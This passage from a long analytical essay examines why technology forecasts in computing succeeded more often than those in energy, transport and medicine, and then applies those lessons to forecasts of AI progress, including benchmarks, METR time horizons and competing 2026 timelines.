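| Steady trends: somebody measures a cost or performance figure that changes steadily | Within any field, forecasts that rest on such a figure do better than the others |
| Natural limits: physics or biology blocks progress | Most failures have technical causes, and computing also stumbles when it reaches a limit |
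| Rules and infrastructure: permits, roads and grids cause delay | Working prototypes arrive on time, but wide use comes late |
| Choice of claim: computing forecasters made claims that were easier to satisfy | The gap shrinks when reviewers compare claims of the same kind |
| Method and horizon: computing forecasters used better methods or looked less far ahead | The gap disappears when reviewers compare forecasts with the same method and horizon |

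### Method and horizon

If method and horizon account for the whole gap, the technologies themselves may be equally predictable. In the invented example below, reviewers score 100 computing forecasts and 100 transport forecasts. Some are quantitative and extend a measured figure, while the rest rely on judgment. Within each type, the two fields have the same hit rate.

| Type of forecast | Hit rate in both fields | Computing: forecasts | Computing: hits | Transport: forecasts | Transport: hits |
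|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range, quantitative | 60% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Short-range, judgment | 40% | 20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Long-range, quantitative | 30% | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Long-range, judgment | 10% | 10 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 45 | 100 | 25 |

Computing scores 45% and transport 25%, but both would score 35% if each field had 25 forecasts of each type. A significance test would not reveal that the mix of forecast types causes the gap, because chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time.

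Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Kott and Perconti report that the success rate in their study was 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. At those rates, horizon alone could produce a gap of at most 25 percentage points between computing and the other fields, if every computing forecast were short-range and every other forecast long-range. If 80% of computing forecasts and 40% of the others were short-range, the gap would be about 10 points.

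But computing forecasts were also more accurate in reviews where the horizon hardly varied. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were all for 2000, and Kott and Perconti's were nearly all for 2020, with the same panel judging both groups. Japan's surveys used one method for every field, and their energy and transport forecasts still did far worse than their information forecasts. Differences in method and horizon can widen the gap, but they cannot fully explain it.

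Correcting for method can also hide a real difference between fields. Computing forecasters may have used quantitative methods because chips had long price records from which to extend a trend. If so, comparing only forecasts made by the same method removes part of the effect of those records on accuracy.

The gap also depends on how forecasts are scored. Fye and colleagues found that expert judgment produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Ignoring dates will therefore favor fields that rely on experts over fields with good measurements, and checking dates will do the reverse.

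### What a proper test would need

Muehlhauser describes the ideal study as a series of experiments planned in advance, in which people use various methods to make many long-range forecasts. The forecasts would need precise wording, numerical probabilities and a simple baseline for comparison.

To compare fields, the organizers would also have to match the questions, for example by asking about a prototype, a price and a share of users in each field, at horizons of five, ten and twenty years. They would assign methods to forecasters at random, and the judges would not know which method had produced which forecast. The study would need about 100 independent forecasts per field to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 40% and 60%.

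Muehlhauser looked for a study of long-range forecasts that avoided the usual faults and found none by 2019. Later reviews of technology forecasts don't avoid them either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest by asking experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. But few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005, and his questions were about matters such as elections, economic growth and defense spending. For technology, the best available substitute is to compare old forecasts that differ in only one or two respects.

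### Computing's own failures

If steady trends made computing predictable, computing forecasts that did not rest on a trend should have failed more often. Yokoo lists several failures from the Japanese surveys, with the reasons that reviewers gave in 2009:

| Topic | Survey | Forecast date | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming by voice | 1977 | 1996 | Little need |
| Optical memory cards holding over 10 gigabits, for uses such as digital books | 1987 | 1997 | Alternative technology |
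| Wide use of electronic newspapers sent by broadcast | 1987 | 2001 | Little need |
| A worldwide ISDN network | 1992 | 2004 | Alternative technology |
| Chip patterns finer than 10 nanometers, made with light from a particle accelerator | 1992 | 2004 | Cost and other problems |
| Rapid development of large software without errors | 1992 | 2009 | Technical difficulty |

The software topic fits the steady-trends explanation best. Transistor counts rose every year, but programmers had no measure of errors that fell as regularly. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved mathematically that the core of an operating system met its specification, but that core had only about 8,700 lines of code, while large commercial programs had millions.

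Programming by voice is harder to classify. The reviewers thought few people wanted it, but at the time computers often misheard speech and could not write a program from a description. By the mid-2020s, about thirty years after the forecast date, people could describe a program aloud and have an AI model write it.

As with the amorphous solar cell, the specific invention in the chip-pattern topic failed, but the trend continued because chipmakers kept making transistors smaller with other light sources.

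### Does it help to name a function?

In 1982, Japanese experts forecast that by 1994 an international data network would cover almost every country and connect directly to Japan's network. Reviewers counted this as at least partly realized. In 1992, experts forecast that by 2004 an international ISDN network would cover almost every country and connect automatically to Japan's. This forecast failed, although the experts knew ten more years of history. It described nearly the same service as the 1982 forecast and differed mainly in naming the technology.

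Other topics in the 1992 survey did not specify a technology. Experts expected people to be widely searching electronic libraries of books, pictures and films by 2005, and this happened at least in part. The failed topics on newspapers and memory cards also concerned services that people later got through websites and e-readers instead.

Computing forecasts may therefore have succeeded partly because they named a function that several technologies could supply. For example, large central machines, desktop computers or terminals connected to a distant machine could each have fulfilled the 1967 forecast of "pervasive business use of computers". As with several drugs aimed at one disease, five independent options that each have a 30% chance of working in time give an 83% chance that at least one does.

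The forecast "human hibernation" could come true only if a person hibernated. Surgeons had already learned in the 1950s to cool patients during heart operations to protect the brain, which served one possible purpose of hibernation but was not hibernation.

The other forecasts with the best and worst ratings in Albright (2002) fit this idea less well. The forecast of direct satellite broadcasting to homes named a specific technology and came true, while the forecast of cheap, effective ground-based missile defense left the technology open and did not. The forecasts about lasers and nuclear explosives are even harder to explain by wording. As Muehlhauser quotes them, both name a device and list possible uses, but only the laser forecast did well. The American program to develop peaceful nuclear explosions ended in 1977, after years of concern about radioactive fallout.

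Medicine is also a problem for this explanation. A forecast of an HIV vaccine leaves the design open, so any vaccine that worked would count, but none has worked. Naming a function improves a forecast's chances only if at least one of the possible technologies is likely to work.

The choice of claims can still change how predictable medicine looks. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of 18 possible developments in mental health care. In 1981, forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. By 2011, 13 of the 18 forecasts (72%) had proved right. The sample is small, with a Wilson interval of 49% to 88%, but 72% is far better than medicine's result on the Kahn and Wiener list. That list contained only developments expected to happen, so forecasters got no credit for recognizing ideas that would fail.

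### Rules, infrastructure and natural limits

Concorde and driverless cars fit the explanation based on rules and infrastructure, because working machines existed for years without being widely used. But satellite broadcasting also needed rockets, radio licenses and international agreements, and the forecast for it was one of the best of 1967. Mobile telephones needed thousands of masts and a government license to use the airwaves, but they spread faster than most people expected.

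Technologies differ in whether their infrastructure is useful before it is complete. A new telephone mast serves the people near it immediately, so a company can start in one city and use the income to expand, but a citywide traffic-control system cannot grow this way. When a technology needs infrastructure, forecasters therefore also need to ask how much of it must exist before anyone benefits.

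Natural limits explain some failures very well. In 1992, Japanese experts expected that by 2008 industry would make extensive use of room-temperature superconductors, which would carry electricity without resistance or cooling. By the 2009 review, nobody had found a suitable material. Most of the unrealized medical topics also failed for technical reasons.

But computing has limits too. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising, which invalidated forecasts of clock speed but not most forecasts of what computers would do. Limits also cannot explain why forecasts of solar costs were too high.

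### Why separate parts get cheaper faster

The explanation based on steady trends does well in these comparisons, but it leaves open why computing had such fast trends in the first place. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an answer based on how a product's parts depend on each other. In their model, engineers improve a product by trial and error:

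1. They pick one part at random.
2. They identify the parts that a change to it would affect. The number of these, including the part itself, is d.
3. They try new versions of all d parts, each with a random cost.
4. They keep the new versions only if the total cost of those parts falls.

Suppose a new version of a part is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1, and each existing part costs 0.1. If a part can change on its own, an attempt has a 10% chance of making it cheaper. If two parts must change together, the chance that their new costs add up to less than the current 0.2 is 0.2²/2, or 2%. For three parts, the chance of a lower total is 0.3³/6, or about 0.5%. The chance falls because the savings from one cheaper part are often lost when the parts that must change with it become more expensive.

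Improvement also slows as the product gets cheaper. For a single part with cost c, the chance of finding a cheaper version is c, and the average saving is half of c. The expected fall per attempt is therefore c²/2, which shrinks quickly as c falls. McNerney and colleagues show that after many attempts the cost follows

c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where t is the number of attempts and γ is the difficulty of finding a better version of a single part. If attempts rise in step with production, this is Wright's law. The table shows the result when γ is 1:

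| Parts that must change together (d) | Cost after attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of what it was | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many |

With three linked parts, the cost falls by about 20% per doubling, which is common in real industries. Having more parts in total delays the start of this pattern but does not change the long-run rate. A chip with billions of transistors can therefore improve faster than an engine with a few hundred closely linked parts.

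In most products, some parts have more links to other parts than others do. The part that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. If several parts are equally hard to improve, their fluctuations average out and the total cost falls smoothly. If one is much harder to improve than the rest, the cost stays almost flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, which makes it hard to forecast.

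The model is better at explaining how fast computing improves than how steadily, because Farmer and Lafond found that computer hardware had unusually volatile costs. The model is also obviously simplified, since its engineers never learn from earlier attempts and the links between parts never change. Researchers have no good way to measure γ separately.

### Evidence from patents

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the idea on 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. They read 60 patents to find words that often appear when a change to one part causes trouble elsewhere. They then counted how often six of these words, including "prevent," "undesirable" and "overcome," appeared in about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology.

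Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the word counts account for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. In 20 random selections of about half the technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

Basnet and Magee take a physical explanation from the engineer Daniel Whitney. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can largely prevent one component from disturbing the next. Engines and other power machinery must pass energy efficiently from part to part, so each part has to be matched to the ones around it. High power also creates side effects such as heat, and designers who need to save weight often make one part serve several functions.

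The differences only partly follow the usual fields. Aircraft patents had the most of these words, as one would expect from Whitney's argument. But CT scanners had the fewest and MRI machines were near the bottom, although both are medical, while electrical telecommunications was near the top. Counting words is also a crude measure of links between parts. The study examined the speed of improvement rather than forecast accuracy, and nobody has tested whether forecasts are more accurate for technologies with fewer links.

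### Small units and large projects

The number of attempts also depends on the size of the product. A single large reactor can supply a gigawatt of capacity, while solar takes about 2.5 million panels of 400 watts each. Starting from one panel, a manufacturer doubles its cumulative output about 21 times to make that many.

*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies ranging in size from household devices to power stations. Costs fell faster with experience for technologies with smaller units, and unit size accounted for about a third of the variation in how fast costs fell. Technologies with cheaper units also took less time to grow from 1% to 50% of their market, but unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in that time. *Figure 5.15* from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, shows a similar link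 between smaller units and faster cost declines with experience across 41 technologies.

Wilson and colleagues also used cost overruns from 350 electricity projects. These are more direct evidence about forecasting, because an overrun is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds the planned cost, which is a forecast error. Overruns tended to be larger for bigger hydroelectric, nuclear and fuel-burning plants, but smaller for bigger solar and wind projects. A bigger solar farm mostly contains more of the same panels, so it doesn't become harder to build in the way a bigger dam does.

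Cars and nuclear plants are exceptions. Cars are fairly small units, but they spread slowly because they required new roads and changed how people lived. Nuclear plants spread despite rising costs because governments supported them. Wilson and colleagues compared technologies on one characteristic at a time, so other differences, such as profitability, may explain part of the pattern. Some needs, such as long-distance flights, also have no small-scale solution.

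Unit size explains almost nothing about the accuracy of forecasts in medicine. Factories can make billions of pills, but the uncertain step is finding a drug that works, and mass production does not help with that.

### Scientific breakthroughs and improving components

Jeffrey Funk's *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* compares forecasts based on new science with products built from steadily improving components. In each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, MIT's *Technology Review* named ten technologies that it expected to have a profound effect on the economy. Funk looked up their sales, mostly for 2015.

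Only four of the 40 technologies had sales above $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Another 21 had sales below $1 billion, and seven were too vague to measure. The magazine also missed eight technologies that passed $10 billion in sales, including smartphones at $400 billion, cloud computing at $175 billion and tablet computers at $60 billion.

Funk traces the editors' emphasis on new science to their reliance on university researchers. Many of the editors' choices were research fields, such as metabolomics and glycomics. The four big successes and the eight missed technologies all depended on better electronics or faster internet connections. Smartphones, for example, became practical once processors, memory and displays had become good and cheap enough after years of improvement.

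The contrast also appears within computing and electronics. "Universal memory" and "quantum wires" both had sales below $100 million, although they were electronic technologies. Being close to the chip industry did not help forecasts that depended on a discovery.

The evidence is weaker than the sales figures suggest, because Funk chose the eight missed technologies after they had succeeded. Funk did not score a list of predictions made in 2003 by tracking components, which might have included dozens of failures along with smartphones. Funk therefore presents the method's greater accuracy as a hypothesis for others to test.

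The 2015 cutoff also matters. Natural language processing and silicon photonics, which moves data with light on a chip, had fairly small markets then, but both have since become important to the artificial intelligence industry. Research-based forecasts may therefore be better at identifying important subjects than at predicting when they will succeed commercially.

### How well each explanation fits

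No explanation accounts for the record of all four fields. Steady trends come closest, because they also help to explain differences within computing, energy and medicine. The table rates how well each explanation accounts for the successes and failures in each field:

| Explanation | Computing | Energy | Transport | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends | Strong: hardware had them, error-free software did not | Strong for costs: solar had one, oil did not | Partial: battery prices fell steadily, but sales varied by country | Partial: most goals lack a good measure, and cheap sequencing did not make cures easy to date |
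| Natural limits | Partial: heat stopped clock speeds, but chipmakers found another route | Partial: fits fusion, not solar | Strong for speed, weak for driverless cars | Strong: most drugs fail for biological reasons |
| Rules and infrastructure | Weak: mobile phones needed both and still spread quickly | Strong for nuclear power, partial for the rest | Strong: fits traffic control and driverless taxis | Partial: explains delay better than uncertainty |
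| Choice of claim | Strong for networks: the open-ended topic succeeded and ISDN failed | Partial: fits the amorphous solar cell | Partial: forecasts of wide use did worst | Partial: broad topics often came true in part, but cures did not |
| Method and horizon | Partial: can widen the gap but not create all of it | Weak: Japan used the same method for every field | Weak in Japan's surveys, untested elsewhere | Partial: forecasts made late in development did better |

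## Where does artificial intelligence sit?

In 2022 one group forecast progress in both artificial intelligence and climate technology, over the same few months and often with numerical probabilities. None of the reviews of older forecasts compares two fields so directly. The group expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in scored tournaments) and 89 were experts. They forecast and debated in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that helped others forecast better. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly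 changed either group's views. Participants made their final changes to their forecasts by October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table lists the main surprises reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for comparing AI models. The first four rows give the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the last two give each group's median forecast.

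| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Scores well above expectations | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Scores well above expectations | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Scores well above expectations | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
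| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters' figures implied a chance of no more than 2.3% that all four AI results would happen, even if the four could only happen together. If the results had been independent, the chance would have been about 1 in 32,000, but they were not, because one improvement in language models could raise every score.

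The climate errors were also large, with median forecasts for carbon capture at 32 and 60 times the actual amount. In both subjects, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, so the experts' better record on AI may be due as much to general optimism as to knowledge of the subject.

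The typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, so they don't show that extending a trend would have predicted the AI scores. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have missed by more than the superforecasters did.

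The comparison between the two fields is also flawed because the AI questions measured capability, as the best result any model had achieved, while the climate questions measured deployment, as a price and a quantity in the real economy. This difference may explain part of the contrast. A climate question about the efficiency of the best laboratory electrolyzer might have produced a smaller error, or one in the other direction.

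### Forecasts since the tournament

Forecasters had also underestimated progress in an earlier contest. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, and the forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the MATH problems by mid-2022. It solved 50%. Two later reviews agree that progress was faster than forecast but disagree about who was least accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) ranks the superforecasters last, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) ranks the AI experts below the forecasters.

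Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) uses the panel's results and other published forecasts to score 18 months of predictions. The table combines Todd's figures with two from the institute's own reports on the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

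| Subject | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (median expert, late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher, December 2024) | about 2054 | 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
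| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The mathematics forecast has a timing error of about −28 years. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution, with a computer-checked proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each. In November AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

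The expert panel had done better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert correctly thought this more likely than not, but it took only about one year of the 15-year forecast period.

Some people expected AI to progress faster than it has. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, a development predicted to take a year would take 16 months. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. The scenario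 put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that four of five settled forecasts had failed, all because they expected too much. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has admitted he was wrong about radiologists. But the Ledger collects the loudest public predictions, which are not a fair sample. Todd found that company leaders were modestly overoptimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

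Overoptimism has a long history in artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the field's name to a proposal for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956, whose organizers conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 29 years after the predicted deadline.

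Not all recent forecasts underestimated AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which people made forecasts for 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasts covered only a year ahead, and the respondents probably followed AI more closely than most people.

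### Benchmarks run out

Steady trends explained more of the gap in forecast accuracy between the older fields than any other factor, and tracking a trend requires a stable measure. AI has many measures, but few stay useful for long. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between strong models.

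A score that runs from 0 to 100% is also easy to extrapolate badly. Suppose models improve steadily, with the ratio of solved to unsolved problems tripling every year. A starting score of 2% means a ratio of 1 to 49, which becomes 3 to 49 after one year and 9 to 49 after two. The table compares the resulting scores with a straight line through the first two.

| Year | Score if the ratio triples each year | Straight-line forecast |
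|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 36% | 13% |
| 4 | 62% | 17% |
| 5 | 83% | 21% |
| 6 | 94% | 25% |

A straight-line forecast will be far too low by year 4, even though the rate of improvement has not changed. Todd admits to a mistake of this kind, not seeing that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The opposite problem appears after year 6, when the score can rise by only six more points, so progress seems to stop even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

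Scores on FrontierMath also rose much faster than in this example. Todd reports 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The ratio of solved to unsolved problems therefore rose from 2:3 to about 16:1, or almost three triplings in nine months.

When a benchmark saturates, researchers build a harder one, and scores drop back to nearly zero. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other models solved none. In late summer, the same model therefore had scores of 98% on one test and 3% on another, and a forecaster cannot tell from these scores how to place them on one scale.

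Scores from small tests are noisy. The 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro came from a set of 15 hard problems, as a reader of the panel's report pointed out, and the model had solved five of them. The Wilson interval for that score runs from 15% to 58%. Todd gives a score of 53% for about the same date, probably from a different set of problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was still too low, but the exact size of the miss is uncertain.

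### Task lengths and computing power

METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which has no upper limit. METR gives models software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

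The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate has changed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the 50% horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and 6.5-fold at the last, so forecasts based on these two rates differ by a factor of seven after three years. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

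The expert panel seems to have relied on the older rate. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling time of about 216 days. The 2025 rate would have given about 5.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted 6 hours by the end of the year, which still looked about right in October.

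A single new model can score well above the trend, so reaching a milestone early does not prove that the faster rate will last. But the same experts gave only a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from the May result, it would reach eight hours by February 2027 even at the old rate of doubling every 210 days.

METR's measure is a weaker guide to larger changes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows how long a horizon a model would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. The three therefore looked for other trends to extend, such as company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

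In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. This trend is more useful for predicting how much computing will go into training future models than for predicting what those models will be able to do. Similarly, the falling price of sequencing a genome did not show when new drugs would arrive.

### Limits on chips and electricity

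The growth in computing also depends on building data centers. In the panel's late-2025 survey, the median expert expected the world's data centers of at least 100 megawatts to grow from a total of 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, or about 17% a year. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts in 2030.

If the computing used for the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would grow about 4,000-fold over the same period. More efficient chips, longer runs and a larger share of all data centers would together have to provide about a 1,600-fold increase. That seems unlikely, so growth will probably slow before 2030 unless the capacity forecasts are badly wrong. They could be, since forecasts of solar capacity were badly wrong for years. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect training computing to grow more slowly, and expect this to slow AI progress unless AI speeds up its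 own development.

A shortage of electricity would not affect every use of AI equally, because the cost of a given result can fall quickly. A forecast based only on power generation would miss such a fall. The First Proof (2026) project tests AI systems on research problems in mathematics whose solutions are known but unpublished. Between its second and third tests, the cost of running OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36, while the number of problems it solved rose from five to seven out of ten.

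### How use compares with capability

Forecasts of AI use were also too low, but by less than the forecasts for mathematics. Use at work was about 1.4 times what most forecasters expected. Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure about half a year early. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

In transport and energy, forecasts of wide use were less accurate than forecasts of what a machine could do. AI differs partly because its first uses need little new equipment. An office worker can open a chatbot on an existing computer, and the employer can cancel the subscription the next month. But trying a tool is an early stage of deployment, and the number of people who have tried it is little help in predicting when hospitals, courts or railways will rely on it for decisions that can hurt people.

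### Proofs, research papers and patients

Forecasts about AI are easier to judge when they deal separately with tasks that have checkable answers, open-ended work, and the use of AI in fields such as medicine.

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. A program can verify a formal proof or run a piece of code in minutes, so developers can reward correct answers during training and let a model try again when it fails. In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary computing on the company's most expensive consumer plan.

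By those figures, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems. As with drugs, a forecast that at least one problem on a long list would be solved was therefore very likely to be right, while a forecast that a particular problem would be solved was likely to be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a related warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their successes and not their failures, so outsiders often see how many problems were solved but not how many were tried.

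Open-ended work has no automatic check. Somebody has to choose a worthwhile question, decide when the evidence is good enough and explain the result to others. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents carried out such research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The First Proof tests show a milder version of the same weakness. The best system solved nine of ten problems, but a third of its answers got negative marks for their writing, and the reviewers found adequate citations in only seven.

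AI systems may still become able to do open-ended work soon. Reviewers found the systems' citations much better than in the previous test. But forecasters have no long record of open-ended performance to extend. Much like Gordon Bell with speech recognition, they can see improvement but don't know how much more is needed.

Medicine and transport have delays that better AI models do not remove. A drug that enters human trials in 2027 would reach patients in about 2037 if development still took ten years. Better AI could raise the share of drugs that succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation and new rules could also shorten testing. Anyone forecasting cures in the early 2030s therefore also has to forecast what trials and regulators will do. Driverless taxis face similar delays on a smaller scale. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways when they were already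 carrying passengers there.

### Two readings of the same evidence

In November 2026, two groups of researchers published opposite expectations on the same day. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such AI would rather lay off all its human researchers and keep the AI ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The paper also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

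Their main evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. They then use several methods to forecast the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
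| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but the methods overlap, since most use data from one company or depend on METR's estimate. That estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation means a speed-up from AI alone of 1.2 to 2.4 times.

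The fourth method also relies on unusual simulations. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their *AI 2027* scenario was closer to events than most forecasts, yet AI is now speeding up research faster than they expected.

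Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology. They argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly it changes society. Two of them made this argument earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They take the automation of AI research seriously but think most tests of it use tasks with easily checked answers. They see "a growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

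Neither group's main forecast would fail if AI transformed research inside a few companies in 2027 while hospitals changed slowly. They disagree mainly about open-ended research. The AI Futures Project's forecast requires AI to do that work better than the best people by about the end of 2027. The growing chasm implies that AI will fall short there even as it does better on checkable problems.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models, which will give a partial test. If expert reviewers regularly accept the agents' papers during 2027, the gap will have closed. If they still reject them at the end of the year, the AI Futures Project's forecast will very probably have been too early. Only Kapoor and colleagues predict that organizations will hold back AI's effects on the wider economy however good AI gets. That claim will be harder to score because their theses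 have no dates.

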